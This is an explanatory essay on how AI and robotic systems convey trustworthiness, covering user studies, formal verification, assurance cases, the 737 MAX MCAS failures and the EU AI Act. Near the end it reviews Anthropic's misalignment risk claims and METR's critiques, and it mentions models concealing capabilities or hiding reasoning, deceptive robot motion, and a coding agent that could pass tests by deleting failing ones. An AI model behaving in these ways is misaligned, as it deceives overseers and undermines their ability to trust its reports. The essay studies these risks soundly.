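A robot's physical presence seems to make people more cooperative. Bainbridge and colleagues compared a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen. The robot communicated only through gestures. According to Israelsen, people were more likely to cooperate with the robot in the room, which the researchers attributed to greater trust. Presence may also help explain why people in a real corridor followed a robot that had failed, while people in the virtual maze often did not. But the corridor also had smoke, an alarm and researchers nearby, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of presence.

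A robot's appearance can suggest its purpose. Serena Booth, a student, had a robot wait outside a locked dormitory and ask people to let it in. According to Robohub's *In automation we trust*, individuals did so in 19% of trials and groups in 71%. When the robot was disguised as a food delivery robot, Wagner reports, about 80% of individuals let it in. The disguise gave people a familiar reason for the robot to be there, which, in terms of McKnight and Chervany's model, made the situation look normal. The disguise did not show who had sent the robot or what it was carrying.

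In the same experiment, 15 participants identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They probably didn't trust it, so compliance can be a poor measure of trust.

Israelsen and Ahmed give their own example of misleading looks, a robot with old tyres. Like the escort vehicle's rust, the tyres may lower trust in good software, although they are mainly evidence of how the vehicle will handle mud. The supervisor might reason that people who neglect tyres also neglect software updates, which would make the tyres weak evidence about the planner too. That depends on whether the same people maintain both, which she is unlikely to know.

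### Silence

Users may take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, but some agents, such as image classifiers, can fail without giving one. How much users should infer from silence depends on whether the agent could have detected the problem.

Suppose a sensor fault affects 10% of escorts. The vehicle has a fault detector that catches 60% of faults and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other escorts. If it gives no warning, the probability of a fault is

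(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045

Silence has cut the risk from 10% to 4.5%, so the supervisor is right to be somewhat reassured. If the vehicle has no fault detector, the risk after silence is still 10%, but she sees the same blank screen. A display that shows "Sensors checked at 14:05: no fault found" would let her tell these cases apart and make the implicit assurance explicit. It should also show the detector's record, because she could easily overrate a detector that misses four faults in ten.

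A plain statement from a language model, with no "I'm sure" or "I think", apparently reassures users much as silence does. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. It also found that, in human preference data used to train models, people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Training on such preferences may therefore remove the phrases that would have warned users.

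### Length, fluency and warmth in language models

Users can judge a chatbot by the form of its answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's explanations of its answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. With the model's default explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

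Inferring knowledge from detail would often be reasonable with a human author, because someone who knows little about a subject usually finds it hard to write three detailed paragraphs on it. A language model can easily produce those paragraphs whether its answer is right or wrong, so the user is applying a rule she learned from people to a system for which it doesn't hold.

Steyvers and colleagues also turned the wording of the explanations from an implicit assurance into an explicit, informative one by matching it to the model's internal confidence in each answer. People's estimates then came closer to the model's confidence, and people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

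Whether a system expresses uncertainty in the first person may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less and were more often right. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Since both kinds of phrase express uncertainty, a designer could choose between them for style and unintentionally change how much people relied on the system.

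A warm tone may be a sign of lower accuracy in a language model. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to respond more warmly. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. Users who take a friendly tone as a sign of a careful adviser would therefore misjudge these models.

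However, this study measured the models' errors, not whether users relied more on the warmer versions. *Personalized to Persuade*, which did measure reliance, found no evidence that warmth affected reliance through trust. The case against length is currently stronger, because Steyvers and colleagues showed that length changed people's confidence and could do so without improving accuracy.

### Motion that shows a goal

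Since people will interpret an agent's behaviour anyway, designers can choose behaviour that leads them to the right conclusion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, did this for robot movements. An efficient movement may not reveal its goal until late. When two cups stand close together, a robot's shortest path to one looks much like its shortest path to the other. A path that curves out to the side of the intended cup is longer, but it lets an onlooker guess the goal earlier.

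The method assumes that onlookers expect a robot to be roughly efficient. For each possible goal G, they consider how much longer the whole trip would be, given the path so far, than the shortest trip from the start:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−extra distance for G)

In the escort example, let the north and south exits both be 10 km away and equally likely, and measure the extra distance in kilometres. A central road leads efficiently to both. After 4 km on it, each exit is 6 km away, so neither involves any extra distance, and the supervisor still gives each exit a 50% chance. After 4 km on a more northerly road, the north exit is 6.5 km away and the south exit 9 km. The extra distances are 0.5 km and 3 km, so the probability of the north exit is

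e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.92

The vehicle has driven an extra half kilometre to make its goal clear. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner scores a path by averaging the probability of the true goal along the way, giving more weight to early moments. It also limits how inefficient the path can be, because an onlooker who sees a very strange detour may stop assuming that the robot is trying to be efficient and wonder what it is doing.

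Israelsen describes a test in which people watched a moving point and guessed its goal before it arrived. They guessed more accurately when the motion was legible. The test measured predictability directly but included no questions about trust. Szafir and colleagues applied a similar idea to a quadcopter, using its flight patterns and lights to indicate where it was about to go.

Legible motion would reveal the escort vehicle's destination to the pursuer as well as the supervisor. *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2014) showed that the same mathematics can also be used to mislead, by choosing a path that makes the wrong goal look likely. Here it would be better for the vehicle to drive the central road and show its destination on the supervisor's screen.

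### Motion that shows inability

A robot that can't do its task often just stops, which leaves the user to guess what it was trying to do and why it failed. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements to show both. Their software takes the motion that would have completed the task and looks for the most similar motion that the robot can physically perform. A robot arm that can't lift a heavy cup might grip it and strain upward while the cup stays on the table. The upward direction shows that the arm is trying to lift the cup, and the strain shows that the cup is too heavy.

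In their user study, people understood from such movements what the robot was attempting and why it could not succeed. They also thought better of the robot and were more willing to work with it again. That added willingness is appropriate if people now give the robot lighter cups. If they merely find the effort endearing and keep giving it heavy ones, the motion has raised trust without improving how they use the robot. A later test could let participants assign the robot's next tasks and count how many of them it can do.

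Movements of this kind are explicit assurances, but they look like ordinary behaviour to the user, which makes them easy to understand and hard to question. A user may treat a printed message as the manufacturer's claim, but she is likely to take a straining arm as direct evidence that the cup is too heavy. If the arm has really stopped because of a software fault, a programmed show of effort will lead her to look for a lighter cup when she should restart the robot.

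### Finding implicit assurances before release

To find these effects in advance, a designer could first ask new users to think aloud while they watch the agent succeed, fail and do nothing. Failures should be included because users may miss them. In Robinette and colleagues' pilot runs, the participants did not know that the robot had hit a wall, although the researchers did. The designer can also ask open questions. Salem and colleagues learned from written answers that many people had followed instructions without questioning them, which the trust ratings could not have shown. To learn what users infer from silence, the designer can ask what they think the screen would show if a sensor failed. If they describe a warning that does not exist, the blank screen is falsely reassuring them.

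Interviews reveal what people notice and can explain, but not how much it affects their decisions. To measure that, the designer has to vary a feature while keeping the agent's ability the same. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, but the designer need not test them all. If 200 people each see a random combination, about 100 will see any given feature and 100 will not. Such a test would probably detect a feature that raised acceptance of the agent's plans from 60% to 80%, but it could easily miss a rise to 65%. If none of the ten features has any effect, separate tests at the usual 5% level still give about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to matter (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the designer should repeat the test for any feature that stands out.

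Such tests are easy to run for language models, because a designer can present the same answer in a short and a long version. They are harder to run for robots used in dangerous situations. People in the virtual maze abandoned a poor guide far more often than people in the smoky corridor did, so results from a simulation may be misleading. Researchers can't ethically expose people to a real fire, and as Salem and colleagues note, participants may feel safe because they know a university has approved the study. Salem and colleagues recommend observing people in more natural settings and over longer periods. Even a long trial may miss a case they raise, in which a robot works correctly for two years and then makes one serious mistake.

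Before deciding what to do about an implicit assurance, the designer needs to know whether the feature behind it goes with better or worse performance. If supervisors reject good plans because the vehicle has old tyres, new tyres may reduce disuse. But if the planner is weak, supervisors may be checking its routes only because of the old tyres, and replacing them would increase misuse unless the designer also gave supervisors a better reason for caution.

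## How do assurances to users differ from verification and certification?

Soft assurances are for the person using an agent, while hard assurances are for the people who verify, certify or regulate it. Israelsen and Ahmed note that users often can't relate to hard assurances, and that designers rarely use them to adjust a user's trust in real time.

| | Soft assurance | Hard assurance |
|---|---|---|
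| Audience | The person using the agent | Engineers, certifiers and regulators |
| Question answered | Should I rely on it for this task, now? | Does it meet its specification well enough for us to permit its use? |
| Evidence | Confidence reports, explanations, visible behaviour | Proofs, tests, design reviews, development records |
| Timing | During use, often within seconds | Mostly before release, and again after changes |
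| What counts as success | The user relies on the agent when she should | The authority's confidence is high enough and the evidence justifies it |
| Typical failure | It convinces the user but is wrong, or is right but ignored | The specification omits a hazard, or an assumption is false |

Hard and soft assurances can concern the same fact. Suppose engineers prove that the escort vehicle can always stop within 30 metres on a dry road. The proof is a hard assurance for the certifier. If the vehicle also displays "Stopping distance: under 30 m on dry roads", the message is a soft assurance for the supervisor and may help her decide how closely the convoy should follow.

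### Formal verification

Formal verification requires a *model*, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and a *specification*, an exact description of what the system must do or avoid. Engineers then use a proof or an exhaustive search to show that every behaviour possible in the model meets the specification. Testing covers only the runs that engineers try.

Suppose the convoy can reach the exit through either a west junction or an east junction. A middle junction connects these two, and the pursuer is always at one of the three. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring junction, but it can't reach the start or the exit. The convoy moves at the same time as the pursuer and always knows where it is. The specification has two requirements:

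1. The convoy is never at the same junction as the pursuer.
2. The convoy eventually reaches the exit.

The vehicle follows a simple rule. It takes the opposite side from the pursuer, waits at the start if the pursuer is in the middle, and drives to the exit once it reaches a side junction. A model checker, a program that searches every possible state, would go through these cases:

| Convoy | Pursuer | Convoy's next position | Pursuer's possible next positions |
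|---|---|---|---|
| Start | West | East | West, middle |
| Start | East | West | East, middle |
| Start | Middle | Start | West, middle, east |
| East | West or middle | Exit | Any of the three |
| West | East or middle | Exit | Any of the three |

The first requirement holds because the convoy and the pursuer never arrive at the same junction. The second fails, and the checker would produce a counterexample in which the pursuer stays in the middle and the convoy waits forever. If engineers assume that the pursuer always leaves the middle within three steps, the convoy exits within five, since it waits for at most three steps, then takes one to a side junction and one to the exit.

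A realistic network has far more states. With 50 possible positions each for the convoy and the pursuer, and 30 sensors that are either on or off, there are 50 × 50 × 2³⁰ states, or about 2.7 trillion. Engineers often have to simplify such a model before they can check it, and simplifying it can make it less like the real roads.

### What the proof leaves out

John Rushby of SRI, a research institute, treats formal verification as one piece of evidence in a larger argument. Engineers must also show that the model matches the implementation, that the formal specification captures what they intended, that the verified version is the one in use, and that the verification tools are sound.

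In the escort example, the assumption that the vehicle always knows the pursuer's position is false, because the vehicle's sensors are intermittent and give false alarms. Suppose that on one mission in 50 the sensors show the pursuer in the west when it is in the middle. The convoy sets off for the east junction, and half the time the pursuer moves there too, so it catches the convoy on 1% of missions even though the proof contains no mistake. A pursuer fast enough to cross two roads in one step would violate another assumption.

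The specification also leaves out pedestrians, fuel and the passenger's health. A vehicle that never left its starting point would satisfy the first requirement, so engineers could truthfully call it "proven to avoid capture".

The model does not include the supervisor either. If she sees the vehicle waiting while the pursuer is nearby, she may think it has broken down, take manual control and drive to a junction that the pursuer can reach in one step. The message "Waiting: the pursuer can reach both roads" might prevent this. The proof covers what the vehicle does under its own control, so the passenger benefits from it only if the supervisor leaves the vehicle in control.

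### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a set of explicit arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. For the escort vehicle, the main claim might be that it can safely lead convoys through a particular network in daylight. Engineers could support it with four smaller claims:

- The planner avoids the pursuer when it knows where the pursuer is (evidence: a proof).
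- The sensors locate the pursuer accurately enough (evidence: field trials).
- Supervisors take control when they should and otherwise leave the vehicle alone (evidence: experiments with users).
- The installed software is the version that engineers verified (evidence: development records).

Rushby argues that reviewers should judge the evidence and the reasoning differently. For the evidence, they should ask what the engineers know, such as whether the field trials show that the sensors are accurate, and for the reasoning, they should use logic to check whether the four claims together establish the main one. Here the four claims probably don't, because none of them covers the brakes.

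An argument can also be weaker than its individual claims. If each of the four claims is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence laboratory, divides assurance evidence into process-based evidence, about how engineers developed the system, and product-based evidence, from examining or testing the result. The guide also recommends looking for evidence against the system, and warns that developers who find none have probably not looked hard enough. It stresses that assurance is not a guarantee.

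According to Dstl, such arguments are harder to build for AI. Engineers of traditional systems break a clear requirement into precise ones that they can test. Requirements for autonomous systems are often vague because the systems have to work in uncertain surroundings. The escort supervisor may want a trained planner to "avoid unnecessary risk", but no single test can show that it does.

Evidence about the design can make test results much more informative. Suppose the vehicle's software completes 300 runs without a failure. If engineers began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance that it will complete another 3,000 is 301/3,301, or about 9%. Now suppose they had examined the design and were already 90% confident that the software had no faults. Let x be the chance that faulty software would pass the first 300 runs. It would then pass all 3,300 with probability x¹¹,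 so the chance of another 3,000 successes is

(0.9 + 0.1x¹¹) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

This is at least 92% whatever the value of x. Rushby, who credits the underlying result to Strigini, Povyakalo and Bishop, considers it the best explanation of how assurance works. The result depends on the 90% being justified and on later missions resembling the tests. Rushby also explains why it is difficult to test self-driving cars by "collecting miles". In one set of scenarios, 26 covered half of all pedestrian accidents, but the other half required 5,287.

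Hard and soft assurance overlap in the claim about supervisors. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) calls a system trustworthy only if it does what it should, avoids doing harm, and works with people who will dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that needs its bored driver to act suddenly fails the third condition, however good its software is. An experiment on a warning display can therefore be hard assurance when engineers submit its results to a certifier, while the display itself is a soft assurance to the driver.

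Such experiments need realistic conditions. Tate cites AI systems that helped doctors find cancers on medical images in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

### Certification

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations. The judgement is legal rather than scientific. Certifiers use standards, usually written by panels of experts, that explain how to prove compliance.

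Most of the standards Fisher and colleagues reviewed barely covered autonomy and uncertainty, if at all. Engineers also couldn't automatically convert the standards' wording into formal specifications for a verification tool. Certifiers may need to know both what a system did and why. A car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit in its database, or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. A speed log would look the same in both cases, so certifiers may need some of the same explanations as users.

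The University of Colorado Boulder group contrasts the certification of machines with the licensing of people. A human driver or pilot gets a licence after a fairly sparse test, because nobody could examine a person in every situation and because examiners already trust human operators to some extent. A similar test for an autonomous vehicle would be quicker than certifying its whole design, but it would be weaker evidence. An examiner who sees a person stop for a pedestrian in a red coat can assume that the person would also stop for one in a green coat, but can't assume the same of a vehicle that learned from unrepresentative photographs.

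A certificate also covers only the uses that the authority approved. If the escort vehicle is certified only for daylight, the certificate gives the supervisor no reason to trust the vehicle at night. She may not know about this limit unless it appears on her screen.

### MCAS: correct software in an unsafe design

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) shows that software can meet its requirements and still be part of an unsafe aircraft. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX to satisfy a certification rule for manual flight, which requires that the pull needed on the control column not decrease as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle. The position of the MAX's large engines caused extra lift that reduced this force, so MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

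Rushby describes how the design became more dangerous. At first, MCAS was designed to act only when both the angle of the wing and the forces on the aircraft exceeded set limits. Boeing later extended it to less extreme manoeuvres and dropped the condition on forces. After that, one faulty angle sensor could trigger it in routine flight. Boeing did not tell pilots how MCAS worked or give them clear instructions for diagnosing a fault and switching the system off.

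A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. While the investigations were still under way, Rushby concluded that the MCAS software had, as far as anyone knew, behaved as its requirements specified. He blamed the design of the system and the way Boeing had assessed its safety.

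The 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, supports most of this account. The contributing factors it lists include the reliance on a single sensor, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training. However, an alert meant to warn the crew when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed did not work, because Boeing had not enabled it correctly. The claim that the software met its requirements is therefore fair for MCAS but not for all the software on the aircraft.

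Verifying the MCAS code more thoroughly would not have prevented the crashes, because the code already did what the requirements specified. Checking the requirements against the hazards might have prevented them. Better information for pilots could also have helped, but it would not have made the design safe. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines how to respond to such a fault. According to Ethiopia's 2019 preliminary report, the Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabiliser by hand. Rushby explains that the force of the air on a badly positioned stabiliser can make this difficult or impossible.

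### Trust without verification

Users can also trust a system that would fail verification. Wang and colleagues' scouting robot with the faulty camera would have failed any specification that prohibited calling a dangerous building safe. When it reported its confidence, people still trusted its ability almost as much as they trusted the faultless robot's.

The users' trust was partly justified, because the confidence figure helped them make better decisions. But their ratings would have been poor evidence for a certifier, who has to judge what the robot will do when its user is tired, untrained or no longer reading the figure.

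Some reassurance contains almost no engineering evidence. When American Airlines returned the 737 MAX to service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate notes that this was irrelevant to regulators but might well influence the public. Their presence gave passengers some evidence that people close to the airline believed the aircraft was safe, but those people could have been wrong, and the flight provided no information about how Boeing had changed MCAS.

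Tate concludes that developers can't build trust into a system through design and testing alone, because different people need different arguments. Regulators need evidence that a self-driving car complies with the law, buyers want to know whether it is worth the price, and other drivers need to know how it will behave at a junction.

### Controllers built from a user's instructions

Some methods produce both hard and soft assurance. Raman and colleagues' software builds a provably correct controller from a user's instructions or, when it can't, shows the user which instructions are responsible.

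Instructions can fail because they contradict each other or because following them depends on what someone else does. No vehicle could follow both "wait at the start" and "never wait". A convoy could follow both "never wait" and "never meet the pursuer" if the pursuer stays out of the way, but no controller can guarantee this. If the pursuer is in the middle junction when the convoy has to leave, the pursuer can move to whichever side the convoy chooses.

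An explanation of the second failure might read: "If the pursuer is in the middle, I cannot keep moving and be certain of avoiding it." The supervisor can then decide whether to let the vehicle wait or accept the risk. She also learns about the limit before the mission. An ordinary confidence report might show her only a low number.

Israelsen and Ahmed note that the method does not formally account for how the explanation affects the user's trust or behaviour. The supervisor might delete "never meet the pursuer" just to clear the error message. The software would then build a controller that provably follows the remaining instructions, and she might trust it more because of the proof.

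### Safety arguments updated during use

An assurance case can become outdated after release, when roads change or engineers replace a sensor. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) propose updating the confidence in the case's claims while the system runs. They demonstrate the method on simulated software that detects traffic cones at roadworks.

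The method represents confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, they are

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then increased the uncertainty because the test data might be flawed. During use, a monitor checks each camera frame and records a violation if the detector misses too large a share of the nearby cones. The simulator supplies the cones' true positions, but a real car would need another way to identify missed cones.

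Simply adding new observations to the old ones would update the argument slowly. If the detector missed the next 20 cones in a row, belief would fall only from 0.956 to 0.948. Herd and colleagues therefore use a rule that raises confidence gradually when there are no violations and lowers it immediately when there are. They acknowledge that the rule departs from ordinary Bayesian updating, but chose it because it responds quickly.

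The rule suits an engineer who wants an early warning, but it could mislead a driver if the car displayed the result as a probability. A belief that falls from 0.95 to 0.70 after a bad minute does not mean the detector will now find 70% of cones. A message such as "Cone detection is less reliable than usual. Take control." would be a better soft assurance, because it gives the driver an instruction without implying a precise success rate.

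### Certificates and pilots' trust

Most users never see the evidence behind a certificate. They trust an aircraft partly because they trust the institution that approved it, which McKnight and Chervany call institution-based trust. Passengers therefore don't have to judge a safety argument themselves, but they get no warning when the institution makes a mistake, as with the 737 MAX, which was certified at the time of both crashes.

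People who operate a system have more evidence of their own. When the automatic ground-collision avoidance system in US Air Force F-16s predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons et al., 2016) examines pilots' trust in the system. The case usefully complements laboratory experiments because these pilots' lives depend on the system.

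The system's developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding collisions. Pilots can override the system, and if it often interrupted safe low-level flying, they would have reason to switch it off, and it would then prevent no crashes. The requirement not to impede protects the pilot's trust, and it also belongs to hard assurance because engineers can test for unnecessary interventions. An equivalent requirement for the escort vehicle might limit how often it overrides a supervisor who is driving safely.

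### Both kinds in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires hard assurance for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and also specifies what the people using them must be able to know and do. Before selling such a system, the provider must have it pass a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider can carry out the assessment itself. That would not count as certification under Fisher and colleagues' definition, which requires an independent body.

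Article 13 requires instructions that include the system's level of accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

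These articles cover much of what a soft assurance should do, but they do not specify how to measure whether people rely on the system appropriately. A provider's warning in the manual might do little to address automation bias. In the skin-lesion experiment in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a general warning about the AI's weaknesses had no clear effect on participants' overall trust. A conformity assessment would be more informative if it tested how often users reject wrong output and accept correct output.

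The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### An outside test of a frontier developer's argument

Some developers of the most capable language models now publish arguments that resemble assurance cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes one section to misalignment, which means that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. It bases its assessment on eight numbered claims, including these:

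- The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal (claim 1).
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has not detected, is very unlikely (claim 3).
- If such misalignment existed, something would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from it (claim 6).
- Anthropic has considered the threats well enough (claim 7).

Claims 3 and 6 back each other up, since a catastrophe of this kind requires both misalignment and a failure to stop the harm. Claim 7 is different because if Anthropic has overlooked a threat, the risk could be high even if all the other claims are true, as with the missing brakes in the escort vehicle's assurance case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from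 "very low" in February to "low" in August.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated each main claim on its reasoning, whether it was supported by enough information and whether METR agreed with it. Anthropic claimed, for example, that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but objected that a model might act on bad goals without stating them in its reasoning. It considered this a significant flaw in the argument, though it still agreed that the overall risk was low.

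The difference between accepting a conclusion and accepting the argument for it mattered more in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but the main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than the effectiveness of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

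A reader who learns only that an outside evaluator agreed the risk was low could easily misunderstand this result. If the current models are safe because their capabilities are limited, the conclusion may not hold for their successors, even if Anthropic keeps all the same safeguards. Similarly, if the escort vehicle has hurt nobody because it can't go faster than walking pace, that is a good reason to let it continue at that speed, but not to install a larger engine.

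The reviewers also had less access and independence than certification normally requires. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR has no legal power to approve or prohibit a model, so its review is best understood as an outside test of an assurance case.

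Two later publications show that the public may still see limited evidence even when a reviewer has greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

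Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that most claims by companies are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence for now. She wants them to publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. Her argument also applies to METR, whose investigations she takes part in. When the most informative evidence is redacted, readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as airline passengers trust a certificate.

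## Do other classifications divide the field better?

Israelsen and Ahmed classify assurances mainly from the engineer's side, by the designer's intent and by how much the agent's core function depends on the assurance. Four other schemes focus more on the user. They classify by what information users need, where users find signs of quality, the steps users take to form a judgement, and what causes users' trust.

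An example helps to compare these classifications. A developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software, to fix a billing program that sometimes charges customers twice. The agent changes the code, runs the project's tests and reports, "All 48 tests pass." The developer has to decide whether to release the new version without reading the changes. She doesn't know that none of the tests checks for double charges.

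The message is an explicit assurance if the agent's makers had it report test results so that users could judge its work. It is supplemental, because deleting it wouldn't change the code. Running the tests is closer to integral, since the agent uses failed tests to find its own mistakes. If the agent just copies the test program's output, the message belongs to user assessment, the class in which users draw their own conclusions from raw readings. The classification shows an engineer that she could reword the message at any time but couldn't drop the tests without making the agent worse, though it doesn't point her to the missing test.

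### What the user needs to know

In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory proposed a model that sorts information by what it adds to an operator's awareness of the situation. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes its three levels, which the escort vehicle could supply as follows:

1. *Current actions and plans:* "I am heading for the north exit."
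2. *Reasoning:* "The pursuer is probably south of the river."
3. *Projected outcome:* "We have an 80% chance of escape."

The researchers tested the model in two sets of simulations, Autonomous Squad Member and IMPACT, and found that operators performed their tasks better as the agents became more transparent. The result supports giving operators more of this information, but it doesn't show that these three levels are the best way to divide it.

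"All 48 tests pass" belongs to the first level because it describes the project's current state. The developer may easily read it as a third-level forecast that the program will work for real customers. A designer who used the model would notice that the agent gave neither a reason nor a forecast. The designer might then have the agent add, "The program charged again whenever a payment timed out" and "No test covers a time-out, so I can't tell whether the fix works."

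The model doesn't obviously cover things that the agent doesn't communicate as information, such as rust on the escort vehicle or the fluency of a chatbot's prose. It also puts true and false forecasts at the same level.

### Where users find cues

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, cover more of these features. They define a *trustworthiness cue* as any information in a system that contributes to a user's judgement of trust, and sort cues by where they appear:

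- *AI-generated content*, such as a prediction or a suggested diagnosis
- *transparency features*, such as accuracy figures, explanations and documentation
- *interaction*, which includes the look of the interface, the choice of a chatbot over a form, and settings that users can change

Their interest in appearance comes from research on websites. They cite work by Fogg, based on a survey of 2,500 people, who mentioned the look of a site's design more often than any other cue.

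In the billing case, the new code is AI-generated content, the test report is a transparency feature, and a green tick beside the report is part of the interaction. A designer who considered all three would probably notice the tick, which might affect the developer more than the report's wording does. But the boundary between the first two is unclear because the agent wrote both the code and the report. A coding agent's account of its own tests may look as official as an accuracy figure that engineers measured and put on a screen, but only the figure is independent of what the model later produces.

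Liao and Sundar also classify cues by the quality they reflect, which can be the system's ability, the benevolence of the intentions behind it, or the integrity of its process. Benevolence and integrity are the two beliefs that Israelsen and Ahmed left out of their targets. Integrity matters to the developer because an agent can make all the tests pass by deleting the ones that fail.

### From the agent to the user's judgement

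A cue on the screen may not lead the user to the right conclusion. Schlicker and Langer (2021) adapted two psychological models of human judgement to this problem in *Towards Warranted Trust*. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, developed the result into the trustworthiness assessment model. They compare users with someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes and decides that the person is an extravert. Nobody can directly observe extraversion or a system's trustworthiness.

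The model therefore separates *actual* from *perceived* trustworthiness. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that researchers have used "trustworthiness" for both. How well the two match depends on whether the cue is relevant to the quality in question and available to the user, and whether the user detects it and uses it correctly.

To quantify relevance, suppose 80% of the agent's fixes are right and all the right ones pass the tests. If the tests catch three quarters of the wrong fixes, 5% of all fixes are wrong but pass, so a fix that passes is right 94% of the time (0.80/0.85). If the tests catch none, a fix that passes is right 80% of the time, the same as before testing.

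The 48 tests don't detect double charges. The developer saw the message and understood the words, but she treated it as relevant to her question when it wasn't. A larger font or a louder alert wouldn't help. The model's main advantage is that it identifies which condition failed, since each condition calls for a different repair.

Its second level describes how one person's assessment becomes a cue for the next person's. If the developer approves the release, her manager may count her approval and the test report as two pieces of evidence, although both rest on the same 48 tests.

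*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) explains that a system's actual trustworthiness depends on the user's standards as well as the system's characteristics. A coding agent may be good enough for a hobby website but not for a bank. Two users can therefore judge the same agent differently and both be right, so researchers need to know each user's standards before they call a judgement inaccurate.

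### Would the trust change if the agent did?

A user can also reach the right conclusion for a bad reason. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) sort trust by its cause. They treat all trust in AI as trust that a system will keep a "contract", meaning a particular behaviour the user expects, and they insist that researchers state it. The developer's contract is that the program will charge each customer once, but the message supports a different contract, that the program will pass the existing tests.

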